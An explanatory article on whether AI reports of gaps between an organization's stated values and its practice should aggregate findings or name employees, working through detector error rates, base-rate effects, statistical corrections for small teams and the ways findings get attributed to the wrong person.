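# Aggregated or named: how AI reports on gaps between an organization's stated values and its practice should identify people

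## What a report of value-practice divergence contains

A value-practice divergence is a recorded practice within an organization that departs from one of its stated values. An enterprise AI is a system that a company runs over its own messages, documents and databases. It can search for divergences across far more records than an auditor could read, and it can report them in two ways. An aggregated report gives counts, rates or themes for a group without identifying any member. An individually attributed report, or named report, ties the divergence to an identified person.

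A stated value is a principle of conduct that the organization has published or formally adopted, such as a line in its code of conduct. Management writers often call this an espoused value, which EBSCO's reference entry defines as an internal standard that an organization sets as a guideline for behavior. Practice is what people do at work from day to day, and an AI can access only the part that leaves a record.

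MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* examined nearly 700 large companies and found official values on the websites of more than 80% of them. Integrity was the most common value, but listing it does little to guarantee ethical conduct. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays all counted ethics or integrity among their core values in the years before their scandals came out.

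### A firm with 2,000 staff

An invented firm has 2,000 staff in 200 teams of ten. Its code of conduct contains the sentence "we tell customers about known defects before they buy". Each quarter, an AI reads the sales messages staff send and judges whether each person has broken this commitment. In fact, 4% of staff have.

Real firms are messier, since many staff never write to a customer, but the task is plausible. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of an AI sales agent, used a language model to code sales conversations for behaviors such as asking what the customer needs before recommending anything. Over 600 conversations, the model's coding agreed with human coding at a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Finding a missing warning is probably harder than finding a question, because the AI also needs to know which defects the firm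 knew about on the day of the sale.

### How the AI makes the report

The first step is to turn the value into a rule that someone could check against a record, which is hard to do for some values. Biogen, a biotechnology company, lists "pioneering" among the elements of its culture, and MIT Sloan Management Review commends it for adding guidance, such as being open about what one does not know. The guidance makes the value clearer to employees, but it is still hard to check against a database.

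In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to split four policy documents into 427 distinct rules and tag each rule as testable or not, based on whether an objective pass-or-fail check exists for it. Only 58.8% were testable. The share was 85.7% for the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-data law. It was 43.6% for the voluntary and deliberately general risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and 33.3% for a set of articles from the EU AI Act. A typical values page is vaguer than any of these, so a good part of it will probably yield no rule at all.

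The sentence about defects does yield one. If the firm's defect register lists a fault in a product on the day of a quote, at least one message to the buyer dated before the order must mention it. Even this is an interpretation, because someone has decided that "known" means "on the register" and that a message counts but a phone call does not.

Next the AI searches the records for departures from the rule. The detector is the model or rule that decides whether a record shows a divergence. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) splits the detector's job in two to check non-disclosure agreements against a company's own negotiating policy. A language model answers small questions about the contract from its text, and explicit logical rules then determine whether the answers amount to non-compliance. This lets people inspect and test the policy logic without guessing how the model interpreted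 it.

A prototype at the Austrian bank Erste took real files through both the rule-making and the search. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, had a language model go through the 90 numbered paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending policy and keep only those that set a concrete requirement for the content of a loan application. Thirty-six rules went into the test. The model checked 11 applications against every rule, 396 checks in all, and returned these verdicts:

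| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception (a departure the bank may permit if someone documents it) | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

The model caught 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank already knew of, and some that human reviewers had overlooked. It also flagged too much, which Voboril considers better than flagging too little. That preference makes sense for loan files, where a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, but it is less obviously right when the alarm is about a colleague.

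One of the prototype's findings shows how much a record can differ from practice. The model reported that an application lacked the required industry risk analysis, which was true of the documents it had, but nobody had given it the full set. A loan reviewer can fetch the missing document. If the finding had been about a salesperson's honesty, it might have done damage before anyone thought to check.

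After the search, the AI links each departure to a product, a quoting process, a team, or the person whose account sent the message. It totals the linked departures and delivers the result to whoever is entitled to read it.

The firm can choose between aggregating and naming when the AI links, totals or delivers its findings. If the AI links findings only to teams, it never creates a list of names, although the original messages still identify their senders. If it links them to people and drops the names when it totals, the system holds a list of names for a while. If it keeps everything but shows managers only the totals, the names are hidden only by access permissions, which an administrator can change in a minute. The Erste prototype attributes its verdicts to loan files rather than people, but account managers prepare most of those files, so a single lookup would probably reveal a name.

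A report may also name people only because the request asked for names. In HRD's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, a critic of tools that flag bullying managers warns that a language model asked for the three biggest bullying risks will name three people, because it tends to give users what they want.

### One finding at six levels

An attribution level is the unit a report points to. Suppose the AI at the invented firm finds six orders for a pump whose leaking seal was on the defect register, with no mention of the seal in any message before the order. All six buyers dealt with the same salesperson, the equally invented Dana Reyes. The finding could go out in any of these forms:

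| Attribution level | The finding |
|---|---|
| Organization | Six customers ordered the pump this quarter without a written warning about its seal. |
| Process | Six renewal quotes for the pump led to orders without a written warning about its seal. |
| Team | Team 14 took six orders for the pump without a written warning about its seal. |
| Role | Account managers took six orders for the pump without a written warning about its seal. |
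| Pseudonym | Employee K-207 took six orders for the pump without a written warning about its seal. |
| Named person | Dana Reyes took six orders for the pump without a written warning about its seal. |

The evidence is the same in every row, but a manager who reads the process version will look at the renewal template, which may have no space for defects. If the report names Dana, the manager will look at her instead, before anyone has established whether she or the template is at fault.

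The levels have no fixed order from coarse to fine, because account managers may work in many teams, and the role then covers more people than a team does. Findings about an organization, process, team or role count as aggregated only if the group is large enough to hide its members. If Dana is the only account manager in Team 14, a report that gives both team and role identifies Dana even without the name. A pseudonym protects Dana only from readers who lack the key and cannot guess who it refers to.

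### How a detector can be wrong

The firm's detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90 of every 100 people who departed from the value and misses the other 10. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95 of every 100 people who did not depart from the value unflagged and wrongly flags the other 5.

The base rate is the true share of people or records with a divergence, here 4% of staff. A real firm would not know this figure beforehand, since finding it is a large part of the report's purpose.

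A false positive is a flag where no divergence occurred. For example, the salesperson may have warned the buyer by phone, while the AI had only the emails. A misattribution is a real divergence assigned to the wrong person, as when the buyer got no warning but a colleague covering Dana's inbox that week had handled the sale. The detector's 90% and 95% figures measure only whether it is right that a divergence occurred or didn't, so any misattributions are additional errors.

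Getting such figures for a real detector takes work. Voboril's test gives a rough sensitivity of 11 out of 13, though even that depends on how one counts. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule compliant because the application already disclosed it. In the other, the file listed covenants (conditions on the borrower) from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. Voboril gives no figure for specificity, because sorting every flag into right and wrong would have taken too much expert time. An expert reviewed only selected findings. A firm that wanted to measure the specificity of its values detector would also need experts to sort every flag.

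### The gap measured company by company

Researchers have mostly measured the gap between values and practice for an organization as a whole. The MIT Sloan study, which CultureX's *Thought Leadership* page dates to July 2020, compared the official values of more than 500 large organizations with 1.2 million anonymous reviews by employees on the website Glassdoor.

To measure official emphasis, the researchers gave each value on a company's list an equal share of 100%. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, listed innovation as one of four values, so innovation got 25%. Quicken Loans listed it among 19, so it got 5%. A company that didn't list innovation got zero. The researchers then ranked each company on each value within its industry, using 33 industries. To measure practice, they took nine common values and calculated what share of the employees who discussed each value in their reviews spoke of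 it positively. If half the employees who mentioned integrity did so positively, the company scored 50% on integrity.

All nine correlations between the official and employee-based rankings were very weak, and four of them (collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity) were negative. *How Leaders Champion Culture*, a later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarized the finding as "virtually no correlation" and reported that only a handful of companies consistently lived up to their stated values.

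The correlations show that a company's emphasis on a value is a poor guide to how its employees rate it on that value. They do not alone establish that companies betray their values, because they would also be near zero if every company lived up to its list about equally well. The Glassdoor reviews are limited too, since employees choose whether to post, and the share of positive comments measures opinions about conduct rather than conduct itself. It also matters whose opinions are collected. *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2023) found systematic differences between how financial analysts see a company's culture and how its executives and employees see it.

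The study gave each company a single score per value, so it could not show anything about individual teams or people. It ends by urging leaders to ask, among other things, "Which teams are undermining your culture?", a question that could not be answered from its scores.

Later work has better data on practice but still measures whole companies. In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) compared how often US companies used diversity-related terms in securities filings with the actual make-up of their workforces, estimated from online profiles and résumés. Companies with more diverse workforces used these terms more, but workforce diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in their use. The companies that talked most about diversity relative to their actual diversity were also more likely to incur discrimination violations. Those violations are evidence from outside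 the comparison, which makes the measure more convincing than one built on reviews alone.

Larcker and other colleagues later studied 315 US public companies that had diversity controversies between 2008 and 2022. According to Stanford's *After DEI controversies, companies talk up diversity* (2025), diversity hiring rose only minimally afterwards, mainly in junior and low-paying roles. Diversity messaging rose sharply, but *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) reports no statistical relation between the messaging and changes in hiring.

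The AIDE Institute, which tracks companies' adoption of AI, compared what leaders said about AI with what their companies had put in place, then read 4,278 employee reviews that discussed AI. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that 27.5% of those reviews were negative at companies where leaders said more than the company had done, against 7.2% at companies that had done more than their leaders said. The institute cautions that this association does not prove cause.

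### What a company can buy

As of December 2026, no product on sale appears to compare a company's stated values with its operating records and report the gaps at a chosen attribution level. Several products do part of this.

CultureX, the research firm behind the MIT Sloan work, sells a platform that analyzes employees' written feedback. In *Wave goodbye to clunky employee surveys, say Don and Charlie Sull*, the firm's founders say that leaders can use the platform to assess how well the organization lives its core values and to find toxic sub-cultures. This is a vendor's claim. The platform is the closest match on the values side, though it analyzes employees' opinions rather than sales messages or loan files.

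Aware comes closer in the records it analyzes. Its software analyzes more than 100 million pieces of workplace content a day, tracks sentiment and toxicity in real time and maps which teams talk to each other, according to CNBC's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*. But sentiment and toxicity are general categories, not ones taken from a client's code of conduct. Microsoft sells analytics of groups' working patterns and, separately, Purview, whose compliance tools check employees' messages against policies.

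Marketing is already moving toward the full report. A promotional article for the vendor Sculture on HRZone (2026) advises companies to map the difference between stated values and daily behaviors across teams, and insists that such tools must support "development, not surveillance". The magazine Internal Auditor suggests that AI could identify senior leaders' decisions that conflict with organizational values, which would focus on a much smaller and more easily recognized group. A firm that wanted the quarterly defect report today would most likely have to build it, perhaps modeled on the Erste prototype, with the firm's own code of conduct in place of the lending policy.

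## Why one detector can be wrong about people and right about groups

At the firm with 2,000 staff, 80 people broke the commitment on known defects this quarter and 1,920 kept it. The detector flags 72 of the 80. Because its specificity is 95%, it also flags 96 of the 1,920. The manager's list therefore has 168 names, and 96 of them belong to people who kept the commitment.

Only 72 of the 168 flags are correct, so the detector's positive predictive value is 43%. It is far below 90% or 95% because people who kept the commitment outnumber people who broke it by 24 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Any misattributions would lower this value further.

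The usual accuracy score hides the problem. The detector is right about 1,896 of 2,000 people, or 94.8%, which is less than the 96% a program would score if it never flagged anybody.

### How the base rate changes the value of a flag

The same detector, with the same 90% and 95%, gives very different lists depending on how common the divergence is among the 2,000 staff:

| True share who diverge | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
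|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| 4% | 72 | 96 | 43% |
| 1% | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 2 | about 100 | 2% |

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through this arithmetic for lie detector tests. Among 10,000 hypothetical criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the test would be guilty. Among 10,000 national security employees, 10 of them spies, between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent. The council assumed the same accuracy in both cases, and that accuracy was higher than it expected from real polygraphs. It also found that the base rate affected the ratio of false to correct results more than either the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it.

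A firm can still raise the threshold so that the detector flags only the clearest cases. Suppose this gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. The list shrinks to 48 correct flags and about 19 false ones, so 71% of the names are right, but the detector misses 32 people instead of 8.

A complaint changes the odds that a flag is right more than a stricter setting does. If half of the salespeople whom customers complain about did fail to warn them, a flag on one of those people is right 95% of the time. The quarterly sweep covers everybody's messages, so a smaller share of the people it checks will have failed to warn a customer. How sure a firm must be before it names someone is a separate question, but a flag that is right 43% of the time is more likely to be wrong than right.

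### A year of quarterly flags

A blameless employee has a 95% chance of getting through one quarter without a false flag. If the errors in different quarters are independent, the chance of getting through all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the chance of at least one false flag during the year is about 19%. If the same 1,920 people keep the commitment all year, roughly 356 of them will have a false flag on file by the end.

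The detector's errors probably repeat from quarter to quarter, because people keep their habits. A salesperson who always warns buyers by phone leaves the same gap in the emails every quarter. In the extreme case, the detector wrongly flags the same 96 people in all four quarters. They are only 5% of the blameless staff, but they look like repeat offenders.

In a less extreme and more realistic case, 100 of the blameless staff rely on the phone, and the detector flags each of them in 60% of quarters. Everyone else who kept the commitment has a 2% chance of being flagged each quarter. This still gives about 96 false flags a quarter, so the overall specificity is unchanged. About 12% of blameless staff now get at least one false flag in the year, down from 19%. But around 48 of the phone users get three or more, compared with only about one blameless person in the firm if errors were independent.

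If the same 80 people diverge every quarter, about 76 of them will have three or more flags by the end of the year. If the detector's errors are independent, almost everyone with that many flags really did diverge, but when the phone users are included, only 61% did. A manager looking at someone with three flags can't tell from the list which case applies, so repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem unless someone has checked why they repeat.

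### From 8.4% back to 4%

The raw total is as unreliable as the list, because the detector flags 168 people, or 8.4% of staff, when the true figure is 4%. But the firm can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong, as long as it knows how often the detector errs.

The flagged share has two parts, the people the detector rightly flags and the people it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

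For the firm, this is 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96, which comes to 0.036 + 0.048, or 0.084. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

The last step is to solve for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the firm's numbers, the numerator is 0.084 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.034 and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 0.04, the true 4%.

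This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. The top of the fraction subtracts the 5% flag rate that would appear even if everybody kept the commitment. The bottom is how much more often the detector flags people who diverged than people who did not. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when that difference is zero, because the flags then carry no information about the true rate.

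The correction works because a false flag adds one to the count and a miss takes one away, so the total depends only on the difference between the two kinds of error. The errors don't cancel for the people concerned, since one person is falsely accused and another goes unnoticed. The corrected 4% doesn't help the 96 people on the list either, because the formula doesn't identify them.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured this kind of cancellation. Language models that recommend products sometimes invent titles that are not in the catalog, and Ravikumar used another language model to judge whether each title was real. Compared with 201 human judgments, this judge made 24 mistakes, accepting 8 titles that the human had rejected and rejecting 16 that the human had accepted. It misjudged 12% of the titles, but its estimate of the share of real titles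 was only 4 percentage points too low.

In that test the raw total was nearly right because the two kinds of error were about equal in number. At the firm there are 96 false flags and only 8 misses. The errors would balance only if a third of the staff diverged, and below that share the raw total is too high. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warned that a method can classify most documents correctly and still be badly wrong about the share in each category. They also showed that a method can estimate those shares almost without bias even when the best available classifier performs poorly on single documents.

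### Why small teams break the correction

The correction removes the average error but leaves the effect of chance, which grows as the group shrinks. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. For the corrected rate, it is the square root of flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / number of people, divided by 0.85:

| Group | People | Standard error of the corrected rate |
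|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | 2,000 | 0.7 percentage points |
| Department | 200 | 2.3 percentage points |
| Team | 10 | 10 percentage points |

An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the truth. The firm's figure will therefore probably fall between about 2.5% and 5.5%, which is good enough to act on. A department's could easily come out near 0% or near 9%, and a team's figure is almost useless.

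Even these standard errors are too small, because they assume that the detector's error rates are known exactly and that colleagues' flags are independent. If one team's quoting template puts the warning in an attachment that the AI cannot open, the detector will flag the whole team. A correlation of 0.2 between flags within teams would raise the standard error for the firm from 0.7 to about 1.2 points.

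Ranking teams makes the noise look like a finding. Suppose all 200 teams behave alike, with every employee equally likely to diverge. Chance alone would still spread them out like this:

| Flags in a team of ten | Expected number of teams | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | −5.9% |
| 1 | 76 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 31 | 17.6% |
| 3 or more | 9 | 29.4% or higher |

A leader who asked which teams were undermining the culture would get nine answers, all wrong. A team with exactly three flags contains, on average, 1.3 people who really diverged. In nearly one in five such teams, all three flags are false.

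The top row is absurd in another way, because no team can have a negative rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the Rogan-Gladen formula often gives negative results. An analyst can replace them with zero, but doing this for 83 teams without adjusting the others would raise the average across all teams well above 4%.

Health researchers have the same problem when they compare hospitals or doctors with different numbers of patients, and many of them use funnel plots. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* lists four parts of such a plot: an indicator, a target, a measure of precision and a set of control limits. At the firm, the indicator would be the flagged share of each team, the target would be the firm's 8.4%, and the measure of precision would be team size. The control limits are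 two curves around the target that form a funnel, wide apart for small teams and close together for large ones. Analysts often place the curves so that a group with ordinary behavior has a 5% or a 0.2% chance of falling outside them.

With the 0.2% limits, a department of 200 would stand out once the detector had flagged about 15% of its members. A team of ten would need five flags, so none of the nine unlucky teams is likely to reach that number. But a small team with a real problem probably won't reach it either. If three of its ten members had diverged, it would get five flags only about one time in thirty.

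*The probability of being identified as an outlier* reports that the true chance of falling outside the limits can differ from the stated one, partly because counts come in whole numbers. With teams of ten, the 5% limits should leave 2.5% of ordinary teams above the upper curve. But the chance of three or more flags is 4.5% and the chance of four or more is 0.7%, so no whole-number cutoff gives 2.5%.

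Shrinkage is the other common remedy. It pulls each group's rate toward the overall rate, and pulls small groups hardest. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used it to compare Texas counties in a study of police crash reports that mention a pregnancy. Adapted to the firm, their formula is:

adjusted flagged share = (flags + a) / (people + b)

The ratio of a to b is the firm's overall flagged share, and a larger b pulls each group's share more strongly toward that figure. If b is 90, a is about 7.6. A team with three of its ten people flagged then moves from a flagged share of 30% to 10.6%, which the Rogan-Gladen correction reduces to 6.5%. A department of 200 with the same 30% flagged moves only to 23.3%, or 21.5% after the correction, because it has much more data.

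The 90 is invented. A real analyst would calculate b from how much more the teams differ than they would by chance. If they differed no more than that, b would be enormous and every team would get the firm's own rate. Shrinkage makes a real problem in a small team harder to find, because that team's rate also moves toward the average. It suits a firm that would rather overlook a bad team for a few quarters than accuse a good one.

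### When the detector errs more in some groups

Comparing groups requires more than an accurate average. The detector must make errors at the same rate in each group, or the correction must use each group's own error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) formally states the equal-error condition, under which groups may differ in how common something is but not in measurement error, and advises relying on it only where stable errors are plausible.

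At the firm, the detector's error rates may differ between departments. Suppose two departments have the same true rate of 4%, but one sells by email and the other mostly by phone. The detector's specificity is 95% in the email department but only 85% in the phone department, where many warnings leave no written trace. The detector flags 18% of the phone department. Correcting that figure with the email department's 95% specificity gives 15.3%, nearly four times the true rate. The departments' order can also reverse. If the true rates were 6% for email and 2% for phone, the corrected report would show 6% and 13.5%, and management would send the training to the wrong department.

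Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Fiedler used an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or labels texts in place of a person, to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than the second's, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting the first model 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie.

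The damage was so large because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 0.85 at the invented firm. For the first model's biology answers it was about 0.09, so any mistake in the error rates grew roughly elevenfold. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The warning signs were milder in mathematics, but the shared correction still produced a clear 9-point gap between two models that were practically tied. Fiedler recommends publishing the sensitivity, the specificity and J with confidence intervals, along with the difference in J between the groups.

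Other work suggests that unequal errors are common. Ravikumar's judge was wrong about 2% of film titles and 22% of toys. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to a judge that compared pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, but the hand-checked set contained no pairs from two human reviewers. The study assumed that the same error rates held for those pairs and acknowledged that this was untested.

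The people who check by hand also make mistakes. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of industrial vibration alarms, assumed that human reviewers wrongly confirmed 5–10% of normal recordings in the clearer batches and 15–30% in batches with many hard cases. In an earlier blind test on the hardest cases, the rate was 58%. The study therefore corrected each batch separately. A values detector would probably need similar corrections, because experts will agree more readily about a missing warning than about a vague one.

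Comparisons over time also depend on the detector's error rates staying the same. If an update to the language model lowers the detector's specificity from 95% to 94%, the firm gets 19 more false flags, and the corrected rate rises from 4% to 5.1% with no change in anyone's behavior. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem. For more than a year, the company has used LLM labels to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. When the figure jumps, staff relabel the same items with the LLM and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real. Pinterest uses these labels only for totals and takes no action against any user or post because of them.

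### A judge that catches one problem in five

The invented detector's 90% detection rate may be too high. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an LLM judge that a business uses every day to check the conversations of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The researchers compared the judge's results with a full human review of the transcripts. In one batch, the judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. Across all batches, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

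Much of the fault lay outside the language model. In 125 of 220 later conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the customer's cart or with confirming the order, but the scoring sheet had no category for this, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail check depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests, not on the scores.

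The missed problems tended to involve several turns of a conversation, such as a customer confirming an order that the agent had quietly changed. Problems visible in a single reply were easier to catch. The firm's defect rule is similarly hard to check, since the AI must compare the defect register with every message that preceded an order. This pattern of misses is another reason to doubt that errors in different quarters are independent.

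Low sensitivity makes the correction very large. If a judge flags 10% of cases and catches only a fifth of the real ones, the true rate is about 50% at perfect specificity and 33% at 95% specificity. Zhang and colleagues offer such figures only as rough illustrations, because they did not measure specificity.

The correction fails when the flagged share is zero. The top of the fraction becomes specificity − 1, which can't be more than zero, so the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate. For the batch with 23 confirmed defects, it would give an estimate of none. Only an independent human check can show what a judge that flags nothing has missed.

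With a specificity of 95%, the detector should flag about 100 people at the firm each quarter even if everybody keeps the commitment. A quarter with no flags should raise an alarm because it means the detector has stopped working as measured, though a manager could easily mistake it for good news.

The one-in-five figure comes from a single agent for one coffee brand, tested on conversations that deliberately included many difficult situations, so it is not a general rate for LLM judges. But it shows that a detector's real sensitivity can be far below what its owner assumes, and the gap would have gone unnoticed if people hadn't read the transcripts.

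### Why rare divergences need many checked negatives

When a divergence is rare, false positives distort the total far more than misses do. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeler wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. About half of what it flags is then a false positive, and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore adjusts its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping the share of violations caught above a minimum.

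The same imbalance affects the hand-checking. The firm has to estimate sensitivity by checking people who diverged and specificity by checking people who did not. In the corrected rate, uncertainty about sensitivity is weighted by the true rate, here 0.04, and uncertainty about specificity is weighted by one minus the true rate, here 0.96.

Suppose experts have checked 200 people of each kind over several quarters. Their uncertainty about sensitivity adds 0.1 points to the standard error of the firm's rate, and uncertainty about specificity contributes 1.7. The total standard error rises from 0.7 points to 1.9, so with an estimate of 4%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 8%. If the experts checked 2,000 blameless people, the standard error would fall to 0.9, but the firm doesn't employ that many, so they would need more than one quarter's records.

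The correction can fail when there are too few negatives. Ravikumar had only three film titles that the human annotator had marked as invented, so the judge's specificity on films was calculated from those three alone. After correction, the estimated rate of invented film titles was below 0% for three of the four models.

Even a detector with a perfect score on its checks can wrongly flag people. Rafe and Das found no false positives in their hand-checked sample, but they still treated specificity as uncertain rather than as 100%. By a common rule of thumb, if n checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 200 checks without an error, the detector could still be wrong about 1.5% of blameless staff, or 29 people a quarter at the firm.

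Rafe and Das also avoided the worst of the problem. Only about one in a thousand of their 5 million crash reports mentioned a pregnancy, a rate they considered too low for the correction to be valid across the whole collection. They therefore used a keyword search to pick out 6,840 likely reports, 78% of which did involve a pregnancy, and applied the correction only to those 6,840. To estimate what the search had missed, they had the model read about 500,000 of the remaining reports.

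The firm could do much the same by starting with its defect register. Suppose only 400 of the 2,000 staff sold a product with a known defect this quarter. The other 1,600 could not have broken the commitment, so the AI need not judge them. The detector would still correctly flag 72 people but would wrongly flag only 16 of the 320 blameless people in this group. The share of correct flags would rise from 43% to 82%, and the total number of flags would need much less correction.

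Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the hand-checks more directly. It takes a random sample, measures how far the detector's flagged share exceeds the experts' figure, and subtracts that difference from the flagged share for everyone. In a typical sample of 200 staff, the detector would flag about 17 people and the experts would find 8 real divergences. The difference is about 4.4 percentage points, which again brings 8.4% down to 4%. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version gives the detector less weight when it is unreliable.

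With the firm's figures and 200 randomly chosen staff checked by hand, their formulas give a standard error of about 2.0 points for the Rogan-Gladen correction, 1.7 for the simple version of prediction-powered inference and 1.1 for the tuned version. Using only the experts' 200 verdicts would give 1.4. At this base rate, then, combining the detector with the experts' verdicts would give a less precise estimate than the verdicts alone, unless the firm used the tuned version.

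## Tracing a divergence to the right person, and what a mistake does

The detector's error rates measure only how often it is wrong about whether a divergence occurred. A named report must also identify the right person, and the invented firm links each flag to a person by the name on an account. Someone other than the account's owner may have used it, and whoever used it may have been carrying out someone else's decision.

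### Three ways to name Dana wrongly

Dana Reyes's six pump orders could put her on the manager's list by mistake in three ways.

In the first case, the six pumps came from a new batch with a redesigned seal, and nobody had updated the defect register. There was no defect to mention, so the flag is a false positive.

In the second, a misattribution, the colleague covering Dana's inbox sent the quotes without the warning.

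The third possibility is that Dana did leave out the warning, because the sales director had told the whole team to say nothing about the seal until the lawyers approved the wording. In that case, listing her name correctly identifies who left it out but wrongly implies that the decision was hers. The instruction may not fully excuse her, since she could have objected. But a manager who reads only her name will not learn that everybody on the team had the same instruction.

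Stock records would show the new seal, and a sign-in log would probably show the colleague. The director's instruction is harder to find because people often give such instructions in a meeting or a call. A more accurate detector might catch the redesigned seal, but it wouldn't help with the colleague or the director.

### How the wrong name gets attached

Shared accounts are the simplest source of misattribution. Several people may answer messages from one sales address, and an AI that has to name someone may name whoever registered the address.

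The sender's name on an email from a delegated mailbox is less reliable than it looks. In Microsoft's Exchange email system, an administrator can let a colleague send from Dana's mailbox in two ways. The buyer sees both names if the colleague has "send on behalf" permission, but only Dana's if the colleague has "send as" permission. The server's audit log can record who actually sent the message, but an AI that reads only the messages won't see that record.

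Software that transcribes a sales call has to work out who spoke when, a task called speaker diarization. It usually divides the recording into short stretches, groups those that sound like one voice, and names each group. A grouping mistake may move a sentence or two to the wrong speaker, while a naming mistake moves everything a person said. If Dana's warning about the seal appears under the buyer's name, she seems to have said nothing. The standard measure, the diarization error rate, adds together speech the software missed, speech it invented and speech it gave to the wrong person. So a firm can't tell from even a good published figure how often a sentence ends up under the wrong name.

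A newer difficulty is that AI agents can act in an employee's name. If Dana connects a sales assistant to her account and it sends renewal quotes by itself without the warning, the mail server records Dana as the sender. Whether the omission is her fault depends on whether she read the quotes, who wrote the assistant's instructions and whether the firm made her use it. The log can help distinguish the assistant's emails from Dana's only if the assistant has its own identity there.

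No published study appears to measure how often these problems put the wrong employee's name on a finding. The closest direct measurement comes from software, where researchers ask a model to identify the AI agent responsible for a failed task.

### Finding the responsible agent in a log

Some AI systems divide a task among several agents, each a language model with its own job. One may plan, another search the web and another write code, and they pass messages to one another. When the final answer is wrong, a developer wants to know which agent caused the failure and at which step.

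Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test of this called Who&When from 184 failures. In each log, three experts marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to identify which agent made the mistake and at which step. GPT-4o was best at identifying the agent when given the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at identifying the step when given the log piece by piece, and was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have found the agent in 29% of the shorter logs and 12% of the longer ones.

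Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs recorded what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions and messages it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log in at least 21% of the cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, released in April 2026, contains 220 failures with complete records. Accuracy rose to 65.9% for identifying the responsible agent and 30.3% for identifying the step. When the researchers removed the inputs and the system description, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. In all these runs, the model was given the correct answer to the original task. With complete records but without that answer, it scored 59.1% and 26.1%.

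Newer models do better, especially on the step. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported results on Who&When for several models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When in 2025, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
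| TraceElephant, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When in October 2026, shorter logs, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When in October 2026, shorter logs, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
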